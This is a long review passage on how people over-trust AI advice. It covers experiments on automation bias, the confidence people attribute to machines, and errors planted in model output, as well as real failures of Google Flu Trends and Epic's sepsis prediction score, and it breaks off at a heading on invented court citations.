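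Moray and Inagaki (2000) argue in *Attention and Complacency* that some monitoring lapses may be sensible. Suppose a check takes two minutes and always catches any error, which would otherwise waste an hour. Checking saves time on average if the chance of an error is above 2/60, or 3.3%. A user who believes that a chatbot errs in 1% of its answers will reasonably skip the check. If the true rate is 7%, the user has overestimated the chatbot's accuracy, and better attention alone would not correct that mistake.

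These experiments show that a reliable aid can cause people to miss faults and accept bad advice. They suggest that chatbot users will check least when they are busy and when the model has recently been right many times in a row. But a pilot can compare the aid with other instruments, while a chatbot user often has to go and find a second source, so the effort of checking is probably a larger part of the explanation for chatbot users.

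### The confidence that people attribute to machines

The AI in Li and colleagues' experiment displayed a percentage, but participants in Colombatto and Fleming (2026), *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, had to infer confidence from behaviour. In the first of seven preregistered experiments, they watched an agent choose which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern, then rated how confident the agent seemed from 0 to 100. The researchers described the agent as another participant in some blocks and as a robot in others, but used the same statistical rules to generate both agents' accuracy and response times.

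The table shows average ratings from the five experiments that compared a person with a machine in this way.

| Task and artificial agent | Participants | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped pattern; robot with human-like timing | 113 | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| Striped pattern; robot with fast, regular timing | 109 | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| Striped pattern; algorithm, no picture of the agent | 56 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
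| Which country has more (or fewer) people; algorithm | 59 | 63.2 | 59.1 |
| Emotion in a face; algorithm | 60 | 69.9 | 70.3 |

The agents differed only in their label and, in the robot experiments, their picture, so these must have caused the higher ratings for machines in the first four tasks. The gap was smaller for general knowledge than for visual detection, and there was no overall gap for emotions. The gap also narrowed as participants watched more choices.

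Participants also used the agents' behaviour to judge their confidence. In the first experiment, they gave higher confidence ratings to faster choices, and an average of 55.3 to correct choices compared with 44.6 to wrong ones. When the agent was right, they rated it as more confident on easier questions. But the same change in difficulty, set by how visible the pattern was, moved the robot's rating only about half as much as the person's. If this carries over to chatbots, users will lower their estimate of a model's confidence too little when a question is hard.

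A good record makes an algorithm seem more confident, even after its performance has changed. Colombatto and Fleming showed 57 participants two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%, with feedback after each choice. They then set both to 65% and removed the feedback. Participants still rated the formerly better algorithm as slightly more confident, by 58.9 to 55.1. Similarly, users who see a chatbot answer correctly about capitals and other common facts may expect the same accuracy on rare facts, where it makes more errors.

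The evidence that perceived confidence leads to acceptance is weaker. Participants who attributed more confidence to an agent also tended to call it more trustworthy, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.38, but this doesn't show which judgment influenced the other. In the advice experiment, 52 people made their own choice, saw an adviser's choice and could then switch. Colombatto and Fleming report that participants switched more often when the adviser was an algorithm than when it was a person. They did not measure perceived confidence in this experiment, so a belief that algorithms are more accurate could explain the result just as well.

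The size of that effect is also uncertain. Participants switched on 29.5% of the trials where the adviser disagreed with them. The statistical model's averages are 1.87 for the algorithm and 0.45 for the person, with no stated unit. If these are log-odds, the usual unit for this kind of model, they correspond to switching rates of 87% and 61%, which can't both be higher than the overall rate of 29.5%. Participants did rate the algorithm as more trustworthy than the person, which fits the reported direction of the effect.

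Participants in these experiments saw only the agents' choices and response times, although HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* describes the research as a study of "smooth-talking AI". The experiments show that people can attribute extra confidence to a machine even when it produces no language, but they don't measure what fluent text adds.

### Speed, effort and conversation

People tend to see fast answers as confident, but they can also take a delay as a sign of care. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* describes an experiment in which 240 people received AI answers after delays of 2 to 20 seconds. Those who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the AI as more thoughtful and more useful than those who waited 2 seconds, even when the content was identical. The delay caused the difference in ratings, but people who rate an AI as more useful may not be more likely to follow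 its answers.

The two results are compatible because a quick choice between two images suggests that the task was easy, while a pause before a longer answer suggests effort. PsyPost's *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones* reports that people strongly prefer someone who deliberates over a complex problem with an objective answer, even when they have only a few seconds to judge or must hold something in memory while judging. Users may therefore find a chatbot credible at almost any speed, depending on whether they take its timing as a sign of certainty or care.

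A conversational manner can also make people less likely to doubt a chatbot. People often assume that machines lack intuition and a human touch. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which more conversational chatbots weakened this assumption. Users trusted these chatbots more, even when the information was "ridiculously wrong". Sundar suggests that a chatbot's reply seems tailored to the user's question, unlike a page of search results.

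Friendly behaviour doesn't always make people more likely to accept a chatbot's answers. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave participants a difficult quiz with help from a chatbot and found that good etiquette made them less susceptible to its errors. Politeness and conversation are different manipulations, so the results need not conflict, but they make it unsafe to assume that every human-like feature increases acceptance.

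### Why human cues fail with language models

Listeners can reasonably use fluency and confidence to judge human speakers, because these cues carry some information about what the speaker knows. Someone who doesn't know an answer often pauses, speaks vaguely or changes the subject. Inventing a detailed answer takes effort, and a person who does it repeatedly may lose their reputation or job.

Bayes' rule shows how much. The odds that an answer is right after hearing it are

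odds after = odds before × P(fluent | right) / P(fluent | wrong)

In a hypothetical example, a colleague and a chatbot are each right 70% of the time. The colleague speaks fluently in 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so a fluent answer has an 82% chance of being right and a hesitant one has a 44% chance. The chatbot writes fluently in 98% of both right and wrong answers, so its fluent answers still have a 70% chance of being right. A user who treats the chatbot's fluency like the colleague's will overestimate its accuracy by 12 percentage points on nearly every answer.

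The ratio is close to 1 for a language model because the model learns grammar and style from its whole training text, while a particular fact may appear there once or not at all. DeepSeek-V3 could write a well-formed date without any information about Kalai's birthday. A model also generates a false reference in the same way as a true one, so making up a detail takes no extra computation.

In comments reported by HotHardware, Colombatto points out that people convey confidence through their tone of voice, facial expressions and posture, which most AI systems lack. Other signals are present in AI systems but have different causes than in people. For example, a chatbot's delay before answering may depend on how busy the servers are, and in the experiment with 240 people, the researchers set the delay.

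Reputation is a less useful guide to a chatbot's reliability than to a person's. Most patients know that a cardiologist's good reputation is a reason to trust them about heart disease, but not much of a reason to trust them about tax law. A chatbot answers questions on both subjects in the same voice, so a user who has found it reliable on one may trust it on the other. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots pose a new challenge for those strategies.

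*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. Until recently, only people could hold a varied conversation, and Descartes considered this ability the only reliable outward sign of thought. Language models can now hold such conversations too, but this doesn't settle whether they understand anything. Freire and colleagues call the impression of a mind that these conversations create "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They relate it to the ELIZA effect, named after Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, whose users credited it with understanding because of superficial cues.

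A conceptual review suggests that knowing a chatbot is a program may not prevent people from feeling that it understands them. That is plausible, but the review does not test whether this impression makes people accept false answers. A user could believe that a chatbot understands a question and still doubt its answer, just as people doubt one another.

A language model's output can contain useful signs of uncertainty. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, the confidence figures that models gave when asked separated right answers from wrong ones well. Users who judge an answer by its prose alone don't see those figures, and they may also assume that a longer answer is a better one.

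### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People sometimes favour human judgement over a machine's. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and let them tie their bonus to either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

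Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation*. They measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their first guess toward the advice they receive. Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, sees advice of 170 and settles on 160 has a weight of advice of 0.5. In one experiment, 202 people estimated a person's weight from a photograph. Their average weight of advice was 0.45 when they thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. The advice was identical, so the label caused the difference.

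Whether people see a model's errors may account for much of the disagreement. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants watched the model make mistakes, whereas Logg and colleagues' participants received advice without learning whether it was right. Chatbot users usually don't learn whether an answer is right either. Those who catch a chatbot miscounting the letters in a word may become too sceptical of its other answers, but an invented birthday has no visible error to make them suspicious.

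*Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) found that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. This fits Colombatto and Fleming's results for judgments about emotions, where there was no overall gap between the confidence participants attributed to the person and to the algorithm. In that task, participants attributed more confidence to whichever agent they watched second. When the algorithm came first, the person was rated 73.2 and the algorithm 68.9. When the person came first, the algorithm was rated 71.0 and the person 67.4. Some of the person's choices had surprised many participants, so seeing human errors may have made the algorithm look better.

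Self-doubt can also lead people to defer to a machine. PsyPost's *Believing you’re working with a machine lowers your confidence* reports that people who thought their partner was a machine felt less sure of their own answers and switched answers more often, although they performed no worse. However, Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own.

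In Logg and colleagues' work, expertise made people less likely to accept advice but no better at deciding what to accept. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than lay people did. Because the advice was good, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate.

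## What happens to people's decisions when the model is wrong?

Accepting a model's answer unchecked does damage only when the answer is wrong. To measure that damage, researchers need to control when the model errs. Some choose questions that the model almost always gets wrong. Others instruct it to give wrong answers, or plant errors in its output themselves.

### Questions that the model gets wrong

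Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Texts on the internet rarely mention such details, so a language model has little to learn from. The model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered wrongly.

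Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers counted "I don't know", a blank response or random typing as declining, and a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer.

In the first of the five experiments, Study 1a, some of the 314 participants could send each question to the model, and the others worked without it. Participants with AI declined to answer 6% of the questions, compared with 36% for those without it. The tool had failed to respond to about one request in ten, so Study 1b, with 310 new participants, used recorded answers from the model. Participants with AI declined 3% of the questions this time, compared with 44% for those without it.

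Studies 2 to 4 also varied whether money was at stake. Participants in the paid groups earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and gained or lost nothing if they declined to answer. In Study 2 (812 people), the rule was explained once and participants rated their confidence after every question. Study 3 (843 people) repeated the rule beside each question and dropped the ratings, which might have encouraged guessing. Study 4 (853 people) displayed the model's answer automatically.

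Each cell of the table gives the figure without AI, then with AI. The share of wrong answers is the remainder after subtracting the other two, and some rows add up to 101% because of rounding.

| Study | Money at stake | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% | 55% → 89% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% | 46% → 81% |
| 3 | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% | 41% → 88% |
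| 3 | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% | 32% → 76% |
| 4 (advice always shown) | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% | 38% → 92% |
| 4 (advice always shown) | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% | 34% → 79% |

If the AI had only turned "I don't know" into wrong guesses, the share of right answers would have stayed the same. That share fell by more than half in every unpaid group, so some participants must have given the model's wrong answer to questions they would have answered correctly alone.

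Judging by their scores, unpaid participants seem to have copied nearly every answer. Each question had three recorded answers, and participants saw one at random. Two of the 18 recorded answers (a white uniform and a green turtle) were acceptable under the researchers' own answer key. Someone who copied every answer would therefore get about 11% right, close to the 10% and 11% that unpaid participants scored in Studies 2 and 3.

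Participants were also much more confident with AI. In Study 2, when no money was at stake, participants without AI reported average confidence of 29.6 out of 100, close to their accuracy of 28%. Those with AI reported 75.9, while their accuracy was 10%. When money was at stake, average confidence was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it.

Money made participants more careful, but not careful enough to avoid a loss. In Study 2, they asked for advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.44 otherwise, and Study 3 had a similar difference. Among participants with AI, accuracy was five to seven percentage points higher when money was at stake in all three studies. Yet under the payment rule, the average participant with AI in Study 3 would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for one without it and nothing for someone who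 declined all six.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline questions. They found no significant evidence of this and concluded that AI and money act largely independently. That conclusion depends on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or proportionally. In Study 3, money raised the share of declined questions by nine percentage points without AI and by six with it. Proportionally, the share rose by less than a third without AI, but more than quadrupled with AI because it started very low.

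Study 4 had much the same result as Study 3, although its participants never asked for advice. A model's answer can therefore affect people who didn't seek it out. This matters for search engines that place an AI summary above their results, though these summaries usually appear with other sources and the answers in the experiment did not.

### What these questions leave open

The advice in this study was nearly always wrong, so better knowledge can't explain why people said "I don't know" less often. If the advice had been good, they might have done so because they had learned the answer.

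The design doesn't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. In July 2026, the researchers asked three stronger models the same six questions and published the replies. By the study's answer key, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got three right and, on a fourth, replied that the pirates' ship in *Asterix* has no single figurehead. All three were wrong about Monica's car. Participants who copied every answer from ChatGPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash would have done far better than the 28% that people managed alone.

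Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a usually reliable model. They also used only one kind of question and small payments, and they did not record whether participants who rejected the advice had looked for the answer elsewhere.

### An assistant that is right half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, compared right and wrong advice from the same assistant. They used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

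Participants could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, always with a short explanation. The table shows the share of puzzles that participants solved, including puzzles for which they did not consult the assistant.

| Group | Without AI | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
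|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (359 people) | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback (212 people) | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback (238 people) | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In Study 1, participants with access to the assistant consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Access raised their overall confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, and confidence did not fall significantly among those who had received more wrong answers.

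Study 2 added a 30-second time limit for some of its 485 participants. The limit lowered accuracy without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the limit, participants who consulted the assistant at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. These participants chose to use the assistant often, so they may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

In Study 3, some participants earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42% of the wrong AI answers they consulted, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback. But they also scored much higher without AI, and wrong advice left them 19 percentage points below that score, compared with 12 points in the other group.

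Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The three studies and a small additional online sample included 1,372 people. When participants consulted the assistant and got a wrong answer, they followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still failed 7.1% of the time.

Following a wrong answer does not prove a lack of scrutiny. The assistant gave the wrong answers that the puzzles tempt people to give, and participants without AI failed more than half of the puzzles in Study 1, so some of those who followed the assistant would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% therefore measures the harm better than the 73.2% rate of following wrong answers.

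Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. These are correlations, so they don't show that lowering someone's trust would protect them. Shaw also cautions in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* that structured puzzles don't fully capture how people use AI.

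### Better scores and worse self-assessment

People can also misjudge their own performance when a model helps them. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message about each problem before answering. They averaged about 13 correct answers, three more than an earlier sample who had worked without AI, but they overestimated their scores by four points.

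Because the comparison group came from an earlier sample, the two groups may have differed in other ways. A second study, with 452 people, therefore included its own group without AI. It also paid participants for judging their performance accurately. The results followed the same pattern.

Without AI, people with low scores on this test usually overestimate themselves more than people with high scores. This pattern is known as the Dunning–Kruger effect, and some researchers consider it partly a statistical artefact. Among participants who used AI, overestimation no longer depended on skill. This may be because weak and strong participants read similar answers from the same model and judged themselves by those answers.

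Participants who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that such literacy may be too technical to help people work with AI. Participants had to consult ChatGPT on every problem, so the study didn't test whether people judge themselves more accurately when they can choose when to use it.

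Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, measured the effect on both accuracy and confidence. They used a program to generate yes-or-no reasoning questions that models were unlikely to have seen in training. People working alone got 66% right and gave an average confidence of 70%, overestimating their accuracy by four percentage points. The five language models tested overestimated theirs by 20 to 60 points.

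In a second experiment, participants answered questions, stated their confidence and then could revise both. Before revising, some saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, others saw the answer with the model's stated confidence, and a control group saw neither. Seeing a model's answer raised accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points. It also raised overconfidence by 4.2 points when participants saw only the answer, and by 7.6 when they also saw the model's confidence. Displaying the model's confidence did not significantly improve accuracy.

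Nearly all of this change came from participants whose initial confidence was below the median. The answer alone raised their accuracy by 8.6 points, but also raised their overconfidence by 7.0 points. The answer with confidence raised their accuracy by 11.9 points and their overconfidence by 14.1. Participants who started out more confident became neither more accurate nor more overconfident.

A person can become more accurate in this way and still make worse decisions. Suppose someone starts at the average for people working alone and can bet on each answer, winning $1 if it is right and losing $3 if it is wrong. The bet is worth taking only if the answer has more than a 75% chance of being right. Alone, the person estimates a 70% chance and declines. After seeing the model's answer, the person is right about 72% of the time but estimates about 80%, so they take the bet and lose an average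 of 12 cents per bet (0.72 × 1 − 0.28 × 3).

Sun and colleagues make the same point with a formal model in which people invest more when they think success is more likely. Higher accuracy alone would make people better off if they only had to give an answer, but when they also choose how much to stake on that answer, the extra overconfidence can cancel the gain.

The added confidence may also last. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research up to March 2026, describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgments moved towards the confidence an AI expressed. People who had worked with a highly confident AI remained more confident after they stopped using it.

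### Doctors and planted errors

Professionals know their subject better than the participants in these experiments knew film details, so they should be better at spotting a wrong answer. An experiment with radiologists suggests that experience helps, but that even experienced radiologists still make many errors.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each. Its suggestions for the first 10 images were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. For the next 40 images, the researchers made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

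| Experience | Right grades when the suggestion was right | Right grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 radiologists) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the others, though there were only five of them, too few for a precise estimate. They still gave the wrong grade on more than half of the images with wrong suggestions. The study compared images with right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how many errors the radiologists would have made without AI.

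In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and asked for the cause. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. A standard model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

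The biased model relied on shortcuts, such as predicting pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over and heart failure for patients with obesity. A model's false pattern can therefore affect a doctor's diagnosis, even when the doctor also has the patient's history and X-ray.

Language models raise the same problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in one group's recommendations for three of the cases and planted none in the other group's.

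The doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The trial had no group without AI, so this difference may include the benefit of sound recommendations as well as the harm from flawed ones. The trial was also too small to show how much a doctor's experience protects against a language model's errors.

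### Better than the person, worse than the model

A model's overall effect on decisions depends on how people handle its right answers as well as its wrong ones. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments that each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and people working with the system.

The meta-analysis distinguishes two standards, as Fernandes and colleagues explain. People working with AI achieve "augmentation" if they do better than people alone, and "synergy" if they do better than both people alone and AI alone.

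In the experiments, people working with AI scored on average 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when they were better than the AI, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved a modern chatbot.

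Both results can hold at once. For example, suppose a person gets 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, a model gets 80 right, and their errors are independent.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 48 | 12 |
| **Person wrong** | 32 | 8 |

The person and the model disagree on 44 questions. If the person follows the model on half of these, chosen with no idea which answer is right, they get 48 + 16 + 6 = 70 questions right. This is ten more than the person alone and ten fewer than the model alone.

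To beat the model, the person has to reject its wrong answers more often than its right ones. If the person rejects a share w of the model's wrong answers and a share r of its right answers among these disagreements, the total is

80 + 12w − 32r

The total exceeds 80 only if w is more than 32/12 (about 2.7) times r. A person who rejects half of the wrong answers must therefore reject fewer than one in five of the right ones for the total to exceed 80.

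A better model makes this harder. If the model gets 95 of the 100 questions right, the person is right and the model wrong on only three questions, while the model is right and the person wrong on 38. The person must be almost 13 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. This helps explain why people tended to lower the AI's performance where it was better than they were.

The mammography results are similar. Someone who copied all 40 suggestions would have graded 28 images (70%) correctly. The inexperienced radiologists graded about 62% correctly and the very experienced ones about 71%. The inexperienced radiologists changed more correct suggestions to wrong grades than wrong suggestions to correct grades.

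Other research finds that people both accept bad advice and reject good advice. Koch cites a 2023 experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI recommendations they should have accepted. His review is a conceptual synthesis and doesn't pool results, so it doesn't show whether rejecting good advice is now more common than accepting bad advice.

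### Is it rational to follow a usually reliable model?

These calculations support an objection to the experiments. If a model is usually right and its user can't tell when it is wrong, following it every time is the most accurate policy. Some errors will get through, as they do for a patient who follows a good doctor's advice. Shaw and Nave themselves write that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational".

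Their results partly bear this out. Suppose their assistant is right on a share q of the puzzles and people behave as they did in Study 1. People with access do as well as people without it when

71.0q + 31.5(1 − q) = 45.8

This gives a q of about 36%, so access to the assistant helps on average if it is right on more than that share of the puzzles. Participants whose assistant was right about half the time solved roughly 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people without AI.

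The same objection applies to the film experiments. Participants had no way of knowing that the tool was unreliable, so its unreliability does not rule out sensible delegation, as Marcoccia and colleagues argue it does. Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile if the chance of being right was above 50%. Participants with AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5, so answering was reasonable given what they believed. Their confidence was far too high for Step 3.5 Flash, but it would have been close to accurate for a model that got five of the six questions right.

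The objection doesn't justify the confidence people reported. Someone who relies entirely on a model should be about as sure of the answer as the model's record warrants. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people without AI overestimated their accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and people with access to it overestimated theirs by about 26. Participants had received no feedback, so they could hardly have known that the assistant was wrong half the time, but they also had little reason to become more certain.

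*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a "fallacy of composition", in which people see an AI do well on a narrow task and infer that it is competent at tasks nobody has tested it on.

Suppose a model is right on 95% of common questions and 10% of obscure ones, and a user asks it 90 common questions and 10 obscure ones. If the user follows every answer, 86.5 will be right and 13.5 wrong on average. If the user instead says "I don't know" to the obscure questions, 85.5 will be right and 4.5 wrong, which is one fewer right answer and nine fewer wrong ones.

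Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a wrong answer. In a film quiz it may cost ten cents, but a wrong grade on a mammogram can mean a missed cancer or an unnecessary biopsy. The user also has to recognise which questions are obscure, which is difficult when an assistant answers all of them in the same confident tone.

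## What harm has been documented outside the laboratory?

Outside the laboratory, people usually discover a model's errors only when someone checks the output afterwards, whereas researchers running an experiment know in advance which answers are wrong. Four cases are documented well enough to reconstruct: a flu estimate, a hospital risk score, invented citations in court filings, and a judge's order that also contained invented material.

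### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for influenza-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, publishes its own figures, but typically about two weeks late, so a reliable estimate from searches would have given health officials a head start. In February 2013, the journal *Nature* reported that Google's estimate was more than double the CDC's.

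Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that Google Flu Trends overestimated flu prevalence in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. Google had chosen its search terms by comparing 50 million candidates with only 1,152 data points, which makes chance matches very likely. Its developers removed some obvious ones by hand, such as searches about high school basketball, which follow the same seasons as flu. The first version, which Lazer and colleagues call "part flu detector, part winter detector", still missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season.

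Google revised the model in 2009 and didn't revise it again until October 2013. Meanwhile, its search engine changed. In 2011 it began suggesting additional search terms, and in 2012 it began offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both changes could increase flu searches even if flu cases didn't rise. Lazer and colleagues think these changes are a more likely cause of the model's errors than alarming news coverage, which could explain one bad season but not two years of errors. They couldn't test the idea fully because Google never published the 45 search terms the model used.

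The missing check was a comparison with a simpler forecast. A projection from older CDC figures and the time of year had an average error 36% smaller than Google's. Goel and colleagues had found in 2010 that Google's model was not much better than such a projection. The searches contained some useful information, since combining them with the CDC figures cut the error by another quarter.

Google stopped publishing its flu estimates in 2015. Lazer and colleagues document two years of false estimates, but they don't identify any doctor or health agency that made a worse decision because of them.

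### The Epic sepsis score

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018, the medical software company Epic Systems released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, updates the score every 15 minutes, and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

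In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the results for a ward with 1,000 admissions would look like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
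|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 22 | 159 |
| **No alert** | 44 | 775 |

The score would miss two thirds of sepsis cases. An alert raised a patient's chance of having sepsis from 6.6% to 12%, so staff would have to assess about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. The absence of an alert gave almost no reassurance, because it lowered the chance only to 5.4%.

The 44 missed patients did not necessarily go untreated, because doctors also look for sepsis without the score. Of the 22 patients with correct alerts, 17 received antibiotics in time, so the score could have helped the other five most. Staff would have to assess roughly 38 patients with alerts to find one such patient, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

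In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traces the problem to Epic's training labels. Epic identified past cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise and when. The model also used antibiotics as an input, which is a form of leakage.

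Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They calculated the model's performance three times, each time using only the scores available up to a certain point.

| Scores included | AUROC | Cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
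| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before that point and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors acted, the score ranked patients no better than chance. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from the method, since Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score, and an early cut-off leaves fewer scores to choose from. But a warning is most useful in that early period.

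Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), published a week after the Michigan study, argues that hospitals need to tune such models to their own patients, and says Epic supplies a tool for testing the score locally. It also reports lower sepsis mortality at two organisations that used Epic's tools, but gives no figures. A different threshold would not have fixed the Michigan result, because AUROC measures performance across all thresholds. Singh accepts that Epic's analysis was correct under Epic's definition of sepsis, but objects that the definition isn't useful to hospitals or patients.

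Epic was responsible for the labels, but hospitals could have tested the score on their own records before relying on it. Two public emergency departments in Houston began using the same version in December 2022, after the Michigan results were published. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined the following year's alerts. Only 7.6% of patients with an alert developed sepsis within the next six hours. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

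Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Hospitals train this version on their own records. It learns from a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

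Sepsis is rare enough that even the better model raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, staff would assess four to eight patients with alerts for each one with sepsis. To find one case that would begin within the next 12 hours, they would handle 21 to 35 alerts. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital can't safely copy another's setting.

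In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version. None of these four evaluations measured whether the score changed how many patients died.

### Invented citations in court filings

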